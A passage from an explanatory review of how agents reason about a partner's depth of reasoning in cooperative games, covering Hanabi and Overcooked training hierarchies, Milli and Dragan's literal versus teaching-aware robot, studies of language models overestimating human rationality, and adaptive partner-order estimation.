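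The SyKLRBR scores are weak evidence about the version that Cui and colleagues built for Hanabi, in which level 0 played at random and the extra agent trained mostly with the top two levels. The failure also depends on the task. Sriraman and colleagues' five-level version scored 94.4 with trained adaptive partners in the landmark task when all landmarks were worth the same.

### Whether frozen partners prevent private codes

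Biswas and colleagues argue that freezing each level before training the next prevents private signals. Work in Hanabi by Cui and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. They found that agents trained with frozen partners learned codes specific to their training run, while agents trained with partners that kept learning had almost no such problem.

The two teams compared frozen levels with different alternatives. Biswas and colleagues used two agents that adapt to each other as they learn. These agents succeeded in every episode with their own partner but in only 18.75 per cent of episodes with partners from other runs, a drop of 81 percentage points. For agents with nested training, success dropped by 5 to 28 points, depending on the architecture.

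In Cui and colleagues' synchronous training, the partner changes but never adapts to the agent learning from it. Level 5 adapts to level 4, while level 4 adapts only to level 3. Two agents can't build a code together if only one adapts to the other. Both findings can therefore be true. Freezing the partner is better than letting two agents adapt to each other, but an agent can still learn a frozen partner's habits, and a changing partner has fewer stable habits to learn.

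The Overcooked comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. The agents that learned together had one partner each, while NestRL's level-2 agent had ten. Some pairs of agents from different runs also failed because they had settled on different recipes, though pairs that had settled on the same recipe often failed too.

Biswas and colleagues support their claim with a theorem. It calls a way of playing together a signalling convention if it relies on an arbitrary code and is incompatible with every other good way of playing. The theorem says that no level will learn one, provided that:

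1. The designers write the level-0 policies by hand and give them no signalling conventions.
2. Each learner plays equally often with at least two policies from the level below and ends up with the highest possible average score. In addition, some single policy must be ideal with all of them, meaning that it and each partner are best responses to each other.
3. The lower-level policies stay frozen.

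The proof compares averages. If Vⱼ(π) is the score of policy π with partner j and Vⱼ\* is the best possible score with that partner, then for k partners

(1/k) Σⱼ Vⱼ(π) ≤ (1/k) Σⱼ Vⱼ\*,

and the two sides are equal only if π does as well as possible with every partner. By the second premise, some policy achieves this, so the policy with the highest average must achieve it too. The learner is then compatible with partners that have no signalling convention, and by definition an agent with a signalling convention could not be. The same argument applies at the next level.

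Much of the result comes from how the theorem defines a signalling convention. Suppose one Hanabi partner uses a red hint to mean "play your second card" and another uses a blue hint for the same thing. An agent with a memory could learn both codes and work out which partner it has. It would be compatible with two different partners, so its behaviour would not count as a signalling convention under that definition. But it could still fail with a third partner who uses a green hint, because it depends on codes that this partner doesn't know.

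The premises also differ in how well they explain the Hanabi result.

A hand-designed level 0 explains little. Cui and colleagues' random level-0 player had no code either, but codes still appeared at higher levels. Sriraman and colleagues started from agents that had learned conventions by self-play, and their level-2 agent still did well with new partners.

The most obvious difference is the use of several partners per level. Each Hanabi level trained with a single frozen agent, so it could exploit any of that agent's habits. With several partners from independent runs, an agent that relied on one partner's habits would often misread another.

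The poor results of fictitious co-play in Hanabi suggest that adding partners is not enough alone. The partners were trained by self-play, so each had its own code. An agent with memory can learn to recognise these codes instead of learning to play without them.

The theorem requires that one policy be ideal with every partner. The Overcooked task with three recipes comes fairly close to meeting this condition. An agent can watch which ingredient its partner picks up and still finish the meal in time, so it loses little by not knowing the partner's recipe at the start. In Hanabi, an agent has to interpret the first hint before it can know which code its partner is using. If the partners' codes differ, no single policy can do as well with each partner as a policy specialized for that partner. The theorem would then not apply, however many partners the designers added.

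The premise also fails at the bottom of the Hanabi hierarchy, because random play is not a best response to a competent partner. It may fail in the kitchen with limited partners, because an agent that doesn't know its partner's type will sometimes pick up the wrong ingredient first, which a specialist would never do.

Training with several partners gives an agent a reason not to rely on one partner's habits, but only if a single policy can do about as well without them. Doing without those habits is easier in Overcooked, where the main uncertainty is which recipe the partner will make, than in Hanabi, where a player can see cards that its partner can't and can use a private code to convey valuable information.

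No experiment has tested this explanation. Cui and colleagues did not try several frozen partners per level, and Biswas and colleagues did not test nested training in Hanabi. A direct test would be to train three versions of a Hanabi hierarchy from the same random player: one with a single frozen partner per level, one with several frozen partners from independent runs, and one with a partner that keeps learning. If using several frozen partners removed most of the drop in score from swapping partners between runs, the number of partners would explain the disagreement. If the drop remained, the more likely explanation would be that Hanabi rewards private codes in a way that Overcooked does not.

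## The cost of crediting a partner with too much or too little reasoning

The people an agent meets may reason more or less deeply than it assumes. An agent that assumes too much reasoning sees a message in an action that wasn't meant to send one. If it assumes too little, it misses a real message or waits for its partner to start while the partner is also waiting. Some agents got stuck with adaptive partners in this second way. Mismatched pairs of language-model agents can make either error.

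### What a walk on the pavement means

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches a person walk somewhere and tries to work out whether people are allowed to walk on the grass. The robot already knows that they are always allowed to walk on the pavement.

A literal person only wants to reach her destination, so if the grass is open, she is as likely to take it as the pavement. A teaching person wants the robot to learn the rule, so she walks on the grass whenever it is open. Both keep to the pavement if the grass is off limits. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a teaching-aware robot assumes she is teaching.

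Suppose both robots start by giving the grass an even chance of being open, and the person takes the pavement. A literal person would do this half the time if the grass were open and every time if it were not, so the literal robot now puts the chance that the grass is open at

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

The teaching-aware robot assigns zero probability to the grass being allowed, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could. If the person is literal, this robot has credited her with too much reasoning and mistaken an accident of her route for a rule. The literal robot credits her with too little if she is teaching, and it remains unsure whether the grass is allowed even though she has made clear that it isn't.

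What these errors cost depends on what the robot does next. Suppose it has to make a delivery. Crossing the grass gains 6 points if the grass is open and loses 6 if it is off limits, and taking the pavement gains nothing. The robot can also ask about the grass first, which costs 1 point. (These payoffs are invented.) After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal robot values asking at 6 × 1/3 − 1 = 1 point, so it asks. The teaching-aware robot sees no reason to ask and takes the pavement. After seeing her walk on the grass, both robots cross it. The average scores are:

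| | Literal robot | Teaching-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Teaching person | 2.5 | 3 |

The literal robot credits its partner with too little reasoning and loses half a point, because it asks a needless question whenever the grass is off limits. The teaching-aware robot credits its partner with too much and loses three-quarters of a point, because it sometimes goes the long way round grass it is allowed to cross.

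### Why a literal robot seems safer

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs in such a table always rank in the same order, whatever the task, on these premises:

1. The person and the robot share one payoff, U(H, R), where H is the person's policy and R is the robot's.
2. The person starts from some policy H₀, the literal one. It can be any policy at all.
3. The robot best-responds to the person it assumes. R₀ is a best response to H₀, and R₁ is a best response to H₁, so no other robot would score higher with that person.
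4. The teaching policy H₁ does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal policy did: U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).

The last premise can hold even if people don't teach well, as long as their teaching does no harm. But the robot has to respond perfectly to the kind of person it assumes it is working with.

The proof takes three lines:

1. R₁ is a best response to H₁, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
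2. H₁ does no worse than H₀ with the literal robot, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
3. R₀ is a best response to H₀, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Together these give

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

A literal robot with a teaching person therefore does at least as well as a teaching-aware robot with a literal person. In the grass example, the first pair scores 2.5 and the second scores 1.5.

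The reasoning resembles the ladder property, with the person and the robot alternately moving up a level. If the literal person is level 0, then the literal robot is level 1, the teaching person is level 2 and the teaching-aware robot is level 3. In both mismatched pairs, the robot misjudges the person's level by two. Milli and Dragan point out that the proof also works for any human policy Hₖ and the next one, Hₖ₊₁.

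### Sixty demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on real behaviour, using demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Participants earned two cents per point.

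One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also learned that someone would watch their demonstration and then play in a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. The second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which wasted moves but showed the person watching which colours were safe.

The robots were programs that watched these recordings and guessed which of the eight sets of rules applied. The literal robot assumed that people chose moves by a logit rule, usually but not always taking the best one. The teaching-aware robot assumed that people also valued informing a literal observer. In its model, each move earned

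r + κ × (bₜ₊₁ − bₜ),

where r is the ordinary reward, b is the probability that a literal observer gives to the true rules, and κ is how much the person cares about teaching.

As the theorem predicts, the teaching-aware robot was significantly less accurate with literal people than the literal robot was with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the teaching-aware robot when people were trying to teach. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the theorem predicts and of what happened in the researchers' simulations, where the simulated people followed the teaching model exactly.

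The discrepancy must come from how real teachers differ from the model. The teaching-aware robot was a best response to the modelled teacher, so the first line of the proof doesn't apply to the people it watched. The model wasn't obviously bad, since its settings came from a study that chose them to match human demonstrations.

The participants believed they were teaching a person and never saw how a robot responded. People who could watch a robot misunderstand them might teach differently.

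### Some teachers are literal

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group were not teaching. The literal model fitted 89.7 per cent of the literal group better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the teaching group. When they simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught and the rest were literal, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's barely changed.

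In another model, each person switches between teaching and literal moves. The best single estimate for the group was that people taught on half of their moves. When everyone in the simulation did so, the teaching-aware robot was 97 per cent accurate. With a separate estimate for each person, accuracy again fell to 90 per cent. The individual estimates tended to cluster at two values, so the differences between people mattered more than how much the average person taught.

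This variation explains only part of the result. Even at 90 per cent, the teaching-aware robot would have been more accurate than the literal robot. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also have departed from the model in unidentified ways, and that the literal robot handled these departures better. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it is inferred from the part of the result that the known differences do not explain.

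The teaching-aware robot did no better at guessing the rules when the researchers gave it the model with switching, even though that model predicted people's moves much better.

They use a small constructed example to show how this can happen. Two possible goals, A and B, lead to nine demonstrations of three kinds:

| | First kind | Second kind | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
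| Goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these frequencies exactly. Under both goals, it gives the second kind a probability of 1/3, so when that kind appears, the model can't favour either goal. Another model swaps the two frequencies for goal B, giving the second kind 2/3 and the third kind 1/3. Its predictions are worse, but its inferences are better. The third kind still points to B with certainty, and the second kind now favours B by two to one, which matches the data. The probability that each model gives to all nine correct goals together is (1/2)³ = 0.125 for the accurate model and (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.148 for the other. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the comparison, but 2 is correct.)

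Similarly, a clone used as a human proxy in Hanabi is not necessarily a better guide to what a hint means just because it predicts more human moves, because the few moves it gets wrong could be the ones that carry the most information.

### Low payoffs and large regrets

Milli and Dragan suggest that a literal robot may be the safer choice. But the theorem mainly compares two pairs with different people in them, and a designer can choose only the robot. For a given person, the designer needs to know the regret, which is how much would be lost by choosing the wrong robot, and the theorem doesn't rank regrets.

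Here is a constructed example:

| | Robot assumes no depth | Robot assumes depth |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 2 | 1.9 |
| Deep person | 3 | 10 |

The ranking holds, since 10 ≥ 3 ≥ 2 ≥ 1.9. The premises also hold if the person and the robot each have only these two policies to choose from. The literal robot, which assumes no depth, has the better worst case, 2 points against 1.9. This is true in general for these two kinds of people, because each robot does worst with the literal person, and the literal robot is by definition the best one for her.

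A designer who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would instead assume that the person reasons deeply. That assumption loses 0.1 points if the person is literal, while assuming she is literal loses 7 if she reasons deeply.

If a share p of people are deep, a designer can compare averages instead. Assuming depth earns 10p + 1.9(1 − p), and assuming none earns 3p + 2(1 − p). Assuming depth is better when

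7p > 0.1(1 − p), or p > 0.1/7.1 = 1.4 per cent.

In general, let C_over = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁) be the cost of over-crediting, and C_under = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀) the cost of under-crediting. Assuming depth pays when

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

The ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 100 per cent. If the payoffs were 10, 9.9, 9 and 2, in the theorem's order, over-crediting would lower the payoff by 7 and under-crediting would lower it by 0.1, so assuming depth would be the better choice only if more than 98.6 per cent of people were deep. In the grass example, the threshold is 0.75/1.25 = 60 per cent.

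A robot can also best-respond to the mixture of people, as a cognitive hierarchy player does. If its estimate of p is right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always assumes one kind. In the grass example, it does no better than the better of the two fixed assumptions. After seeing someone take the pavement, it puts the chance that the grass is open at (1 − p)/(3 − p). It asks only when that chance is more than one in six, which is when p is below 60 per cent. With more actions to choose from, it could find a compromise that neither fixed assumption would suggest.

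Trained agents don't have to follow the ranking. In the Hanabi tests by Fukushima and Puphal, a level-1 off-belief agent scored lower with a level-5 partner than with its own copy. The theorem would rank the mixed pair above two level-1 agents, but these levels are not adjacent, and off-belief agents are not trained as exact best responses to the level below. If a designer had to choose one of the two agents for a population containing both, level 5 would lose 1.76 points with a level-1 partner, and level 1 would lose 4.83 with a level-5 partner, compared with matching the partner's level. Level 5 would be better if more than 27 per cent of partners were at level 5. Both agents score worst in the mixed pair, so the worst case gives no reason to prefer level 1.

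### People who expect a clever robot

The theorem's guarantee about literal robots also extends only one level up. Over-crediting a literal person by any number of levels can only lower the score, because a literal robot is the best one for her. No such general rule holds for under-crediting, since someone who believes that the robot understands teaching might use a shorthand that a literal robot misreads.

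Suppose the deep person in the constructed table finds a signal that earns 11 points with the robot that assumes depth but 0 with the literal robot. Since 11 is more than the 10 she earned before, her new policy counts as the next level, H₂. The literal robot's worst case is now 0, while the worst case for the robot that assumes depth is still 1.9.

Some people expect machines to reason deeply. In a study by Barak and Costa-Gomes, some students expected language models to work out the equilibrium of a guessing game, but the models guessed 50. People also adjust to human partners. In an experiment by Agranov and colleagues that Barak and Costa-Gomes review, participants chose lower numbers in a guessing game with graduate students than with undergraduates. If an agent's description makes it sound clever, users may rely on signals that it can't interpret.

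Milli and Dragan propose making robots easier for people to teach instead of better at recognising teaching. They suggest that simpler robots may be better if people can more easily predict what those robots will learn. A simpler robot would help only if users knew it was simple.

### How language models picture people

Language models come with assumptions about people that nobody chose, and several studies have found that these assumptions overstate how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They compared the predictions with people's recorded choices in 9,831 problems.

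When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the gamble that pays more on average. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with the model's predictions. More capable models predicted more rational choices, with the correlation with the rule rising from 0.57 for Llama 3 8B to 0.80 for the larger Llama 3 70B. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were less rational than people's choices (a correlation of 0.28 with the rule) and matched those choices less well (0.48, down from 0.61). In one variation, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, and its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

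In a second task, models had to judge how strongly someone's choice suggested that they liked a particular item. A person who gives up two other sweets to get one probably likes it more than a person who gives up nothing. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. People also interpret each other's choices as if they were rational, even though their own choices often aren't. An agent that overestimates people's rationality would therefore seem normal to them, so asking users whether it understands people may not reveal the error.

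Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024 using choices between gambles, which involve no reasoning about another player. They found that the models overestimate how well people choose, which is different from overestimating how many steps people reason.

Guessing games come closer to measuring depth of reasoning. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play versions of 16 earlier experiments with people. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost because they expected too much of their opponents, whether they faced first-year students or experienced scientists. They adjusted in the right direction, choosing numbers near zero against participants at a game theory conference and much higher ones against first-year students. But they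 failed to identify zero as the safest choice in two-player games, so a model can overrate people's reasoning without being a reliable reasoner itself.

It is harder to say how much the models overrated people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, gives the models' typical guess as about 18, compared with 37 for people. If the target is two-thirds of the average, a guess of 18 fits an expected average of 27, well below 37. If the target is half the average, it fits an expected average of 36, almost exactly right. The experiments used both targets, so the two overall figures can't show how far off the models were.

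There is less direct evidence about 2026 models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that language models choose closer to equilibrium than people do in guessing games, and that differences between models and people persist across model generations and ways of prompting. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite a replication of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games in which models trained to reason took about three steps of reasoning and people took fewer than two. A level-3 player by definition expects a level-2 partner, but level 1 was the most common level among people in the original experiment. The replication dates from 2024, so it tested earlier models.

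*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the two-thirds game with records of human play. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older GPT-4.1 each won 17 per cent of sessions, Claude Opus 5 won 16 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 10 per cent and GPT-5.4 8 per cent. Of the four GPT models tested, GPT-4.1 did best and was the only one that does not reason before answering. This could be because extra reasoning led the others to guess too low, but win rates don't show whether losing guesses were too low or too high. They also depend on group size, since an average player in a group of ten would win about 10 per cent of the time.

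They also found that, across nine tasks including games and personality surveys, the leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53 to 70 per cent of the spread in people's answers. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human average but reproduced the least of the spread. This bears on the trouble that Milli and Dragan's teaching-aware robot had with a varied group of people, because a model that understates the spread could be right about how deeply the average person reasons and still misjudge many individuals.

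The newer models can reason to a shallow depth when they are told how deeply their opponent reasons. Zhang and Sarkar tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, in games where each depth leads to a different choice. In one game, the correct choices for successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and 15, so a model can't succeed just by subtracting 3 each time. The models were accurate when the instructions described the opponent's depth, but did much worse when they had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's earlier choices. They usually calculated the best response correctly but took the wrong number of steps.

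These studies give good evidence that models from 2024 and 2025 overestimated people's reasoning, and weaker evidence that 2026 models still do. None of the studies used a common-payoff game, where this mistake would hurt both players.

### When each error costs more

After the same hint in Hanabi, crediting your partner with too much reasoning can be worse than crediting them with too little, or the reverse, depending on how many lives the team has left. In the earlier position with five 1s on the table, your partner hints "red" at a single card. A deep partner means "play this", but if the hint is random, the card has a 2 in 9 chance of being playable. Assume for simplicity that ignoring a real signal loses the one point the card would have earned.

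With all three lives left, a failed play might be as bad as losing 1 point. Playing the card with a random partner then loses 7/9 − 2/9 = 0.56 points on average, so playing it is right if the chance your partner is deep is above 0.56/1.56 = 36 per cent. If the team has only one life left, a failed play would lose all 5 points on the table under the published rule, so playing the card with a random partner loses 35/9 − 2/9 = 3.7 points on average. The threshold rises to 79 per cent, and higher still if you count the points the team could have earned later.

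Over-crediting is therefore the worse error when acting on a false signal does damage the team can't undo, and when people often take the ambiguous action for no particular reason. In the grass example, a literal person takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is open. If she did so only one time in ten, the teaching-aware robot would rarely be wrong, and the literal robot would no longer ask its question either.

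Underestimating a partner's reasoning does more harm when the partner has no other way to pass on the information, or when neither player can make progress until one of them acts on a signal. It does little harm if the agent can easily ask a question or the partner can easily repeat the message.

When the same pair interacts repeatedly, it also matters whether the agent discovers its mistakes. A Hanabi player who misreads a hint sees the card fail immediately. A teaching-aware robot that stays on the pavement never learns that the grass was allowed, so it can repeat the mistake indefinitely. A literal robot has to ask a question, but the answer tells it the rule.

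## Matching a partner's depth during play

An agent can start with a guess about how deeply its partner reasons and revise it as the partner acts. In simple games, if the partner sticks to one depth, the agent can identify it after a single move. This takes much longer when players of different depths mostly behave alike, and it can fail completely when both players are adjusting to each other.

### Updating on a partner's moves

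Let P(k) be the probability that the agent gives to level k before its partner moves, and P(a | k) the probability that a level-k partner would choose action a. After seeing a, the agent applies Bayes' rule:

P(k | a) = P(a | k) P(k) / Σⱼ P(a | j) P(j).

Suppose the agent considers only levels 1 and 2 and takes its starting probabilities from the Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5 steps. Scaled up to add to one, the shares of those two levels are 0.57 and 0.43. The partner then does something that a level-1 player would do 20 per cent of the time and a level-2 player 80 per cent of the time. The probability of level 2 rises to

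(0.43 × 0.8) / (0.57 × 0.2 + 0.43 × 0.8) = 0.75.

A second such action would raise the probability to 0.92. Starting from even odds would have given 0.80 after the first action, so the choice between these two starting points soon makes little difference.

The number of moves an agent needs to identify its partner's level depends on how often the levels behave differently. In this example, each telltale action multiplies the odds of level 2 by four, and each opposite action divides them by four. To be 99 per cent sure, the agent must see four more telltale actions than opposite ones, which takes about seven decisions on average if the partner is at level 2. If the levels differ in only one decision out of ten, it takes nearly 70, because the agent learns nothing from moves that both levels would make equally often.

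A strict level-k agent can't learn this way because it is certain of its partner's level from the start. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* notes that such agents read too much into what simpler players do, and suggests using a cognitive hierarchy instead.

### When a trained agent does this without being told

An agent with a memory may learn to estimate depth even if nobody programs it to. Suppose it trains with partners at several levels and doesn't know which one it has. After a history of play h, the best action is the one that maximises

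Σₖ P(k | h) Qₖ(h, a),

where Qₖ(h, a) is the score the agent can expect with a level-k partner if it chooses a. An agent that gets the highest possible average score in training must therefore act as if it had applied Bayes' rule, with the training mixture as its starting probabilities.

The agent benefits from telling levels apart only if different levels require different replies and its partner keeps the same level long enough for the agent to use what it has learned. The agent may also never learn to recognise a level it rarely meets in training. The SyKLRBR agent in Hanabi, for example, seldom met levels 0 and 1, so it had little reason to learn to recognise them. To test whether such an agent estimates its partner's depth, researchers could train a second network to predict the partner's level from the agent's memory.

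Designers can also build an explicit estimate of the partner into the agent. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups training partners by behaviour, trains a best response to each group, and has the agent choose among these responses during play. In Overcooked, this worked better with new partners than a single fixed best response. These behavioural groups need not correspond to depths of reasoning, though.

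### Pairs of language models with fixed depths

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues built an agent that estimates its partner's depth directly. They first measured how much depth matters by pairing language-model agents with theory of mind fixed at order 0, 1 or 2, roughly equivalent to levels 1, 2 and 3.

All the agents ran on LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, and each pair played each task 30 times. There were four tasks:

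- **Matrix game.** Both players choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds. They earn 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so the maximum is 75. Every game starts with the players on the same option. In one version, a player sees only the partner's last choice, and in the other it sees how often the partner has chosen each option.
- **Two grid tasks.** Two players have to reach their own goals without blocking each other, within 30 steps. In the second, narrower grid, one player has to step away from its goal to let the other pass.
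- **Overcooked.** Two cooks have 100 steps to deliver an onion soup in a fully symmetric kitchen.

The table averages over which agent took which seat. The first two result columns show points (higher is better). The others show completion times (lower is better), with failures counted as the full time limit.

| Orders | Matrix game, last choice | Matrix game, counts | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Overcooked |
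|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |

Pairs with neighbouring orders did well in every task, and all other pairs did badly. In the matrix game, these mismatched pairs scored less than the 37.5 points that two players would have averaged by tossing coins.

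### Odd and even gaps

Mu and colleagues describe neighbouring orders as "aligned" and attribute the failures to too much or too little reasoning about the partner. The definitions of the orders suggest a narrower explanation for the matrix game.

Suppose both players have just chosen A. An order-0 player sees that its partner is on A and switches to B. An order-1 player expects that switch and stays on A. An order-2 player expects its partner to stay and switches to B. The choices alternate, as they did when two people met in a corridor. If x₀ is the choice of an order-0 player, written as 0 or 1, then an order-k player chooses

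xₖ = x₀ + k (mod 2).

Two players at orders j and k choose differently exactly when j − k is odd. Two order-0 players swap options together forever, and two order-1 players each wait for the other to move. An order-0 player and an order-2 player fail in the same way as two order-0 players, even though the order-2 player reasons more deeply.

This derivation assumes that there are two options, that the players must choose differently, and that both start from the same definite order-0 choice. It predicts that order 0 would score 75 points with order 3, even though they are three orders apart. The experiments stopped at order 2, where the only possible odd gap is one, so they can't distinguish this explanation from the idea that players need to be exactly one order apart.

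An agent doesn't need to know its partner's depth of reasoning when both must choose the same option and one option stands out, as Grand Central Station did when Thomas Schelling asked people where they would meet someone in New York. Players at any level will then choose the option that stands out.

Other games fit neither case. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* models two hunters who move around and must cooperate to catch a stag. When both reason at the same level, they become more willing to pursue the stag as that level rises, so equal depth does no harm. Learning can also remove the problem. *Theory of Mind* reports simulations of agents that learned about each other in a game where both wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. Among pairs of equal depth, only those with both agents at order 0 or both at order 1 predicted each other badly.

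### Two rules for finding the partner's order

The adaptive agent of Mu and colleagues runs three imaginary partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2. Each round, all three predict what the real partner will do. The agent picks one prediction, responds to it, then checks all three against what happened. The researchers tried two rules for picking:

- **Follow-the-Leader.** Each order's loss goes up by one whenever its prediction is wrong. The agent uses the order with the smallest loss.
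- **Hedge.** Each order starts with a weight of 1, which the agent multiplies by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, whenever the prediction is wrong. The agent then picks an order at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.

With two options, the Hedge weights equal the probabilities Bayes' rule would give if all three orders were equally likely at first and a partner departed from its order's prediction 27 per cent of the time. Unlike a Bayesian agent, which would respond to the whole mixture, Hedge picks one order and responds as if the partner were certain to have it.

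The next table gives the adaptive agent's average results in the matrix game where players see only the last choice, and in Overcooked.

| Partner | Matrix game, Follow-the-Leader | Matrix game, Hedge | Overcooked, Follow-the-Leader | Overcooked, Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 44.4 | 47.0 |
| Order 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 52.0 | 55.4 |
| Order 2 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 46.5 | 46.9 |
| Another adaptive agent | 0 | 68.2 | 51.2 | 50.5 |

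With partners of fixed order, the adaptive agent did nearly as well as a fixed agent of a neighbouring order. The matrix-game scores follow almost exactly from the rules. If Follow-the-Leader breaks ties in favour of order 0, it is right from the first round about partners of orders 0 and 2, who behave identically, and wrong for one round about order 1. It therefore scores 75 points with orders 0 and 2 and 70 with order 1. For Hedge, the probabilities give 73.1 points with orders 0 and 2 and 69.9 with order 1.

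Once the players' choices differ, all three orders predict that the partner will repeat its choice, so the agent never finds out whether its partner is at order 0 or order 2, but it loses no points as a result.

Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored zero together because they revised their estimates of each other at the same time. Both begin by assuming that the other is at order 0 and will switch, so both stay. Each then concludes that the other is at order 1 and will stay again, so both switch. Their losses are then tied again, and the cycle repeats. The same thing mostly happened in the grid tasks, where pairs took an average of 20.9 and 27.2 steps out of a possible 30. Pairs of Hedge agents took 7.6 and 8.6 steps because they choose at random, so they soon act differently and can stop adjusting.

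Over T rounds with N candidate orders, Hedge is also guaranteed to make at most about √(T ln N) more wrong predictions than the best single order, ignoring a constant factor. For 15 rounds and three orders that is about 4, which is a weak guarantee for such a short game. The guarantee also takes the partner's moves as given, so it doesn't account for how the partner would have responded if the agent had played differently. This was the central difficulty in Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility result.

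In Overcooked, the agent could not tell a partner's order until a moment when partners of different orders would act differently. In two games that Mu and colleagues examined closely, this moment came at the fifth step, when both cooks approached the pot. An order-0 partner tried to enter the same square as the agent, while an order-1 partner anticipated the conflict and stayed put. The agent then gave way to the order-0 partner and went ahead with the order-1 partner.

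### When matching matters less

These tests were as easy as possible for an estimator, because each fixed partner was one of the three the agent considered and used the same language model. The researchers also tried two partners in Overcooked that do not reason in orders: a simple planning program and an agent trained with a population of other agents. The adaptive agent mostly classified both as order 0.

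Averaged over a range of partners, the Follow-the-Leader agent took 48.1 steps and the Hedge agent 49.2. The population-trained agent took 49.1 without estimating its partner's order, so adapting saved at most one step compared with it. Agents of fixed order took between 56 and 65 steps.

Mu and colleagues argue that matching depth matters most when few actions are good and players reliably choose the best one. They tested this by adding a third option to the matrix game, so that any choice by one player left the other with two successful replies. They also raised the language model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which made its choices more random. In the version where players see only the last choice, mismatched pairs now scored between 40.5 and 66 points, and pairs of neighbouring orders scored between 46.5 and 74. Orders 0 and 2 scored higher together than orders 1 and 2.

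Much of the improvement may be luck, since two players who choose at random among three options would average 50 points. The researchers also changed the number of options and the temperature together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that an agent has less to gain from estimating depth in a large task with many workable replies, unless the task sometimes requires one player to give way.

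### Cautious and aggressive drivers

Traffic has many such moments. Li and colleagues, whose simulated drivers follow noisy level-k rules, also built a self-driving car that estimates the level of a driver it meets. Their level-0 driver pursues its own goal and treats other cars as stationary obstacles. A level-1 driver expects the other car to keep going, so it drives cautiously, and a level-2 driver expects that caution, so it drives aggressively. Behavior alternates from level to level for the same reason that choices do in the matrix game.

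The car starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each of levels 1 and 2 for the other driver, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule every second. It plans three seconds ahead and accepts only plans that it estimates have at least a 99 per cent chance of keeping a safe distance throughout. While the car is unsure of the other driver's level, this limit keeps it from simply assuming that the driver is cautious. This is a practical approach when one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other.

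In simulations of an intersection and a motorway merge, the car went ahead of level-1 drivers and behind level-2 drivers. When overtaking, it stayed in the passing lane longer if the other driver was level-2. At the intersection, it identified the other driver's level within the first few steps.

The other drivers in these tests were simulated with the same two models that the car was choosing between, so the results don't show how the car would cope with a real driver who fits neither. Drivers also have separate goals, even though they all want to avoid a crash.

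### People hunting with a computer

In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) estimated people's depth of reasoning in a stag hunt, where two hunters can each catch a rabbit alone or a stag together. In their model, a first-order hunter assumes that the other moves without a plan, so first order is equivalent to level 1. Each player finds the order that best explains the partner's moves so far, then plays one order higher, up to a limit.

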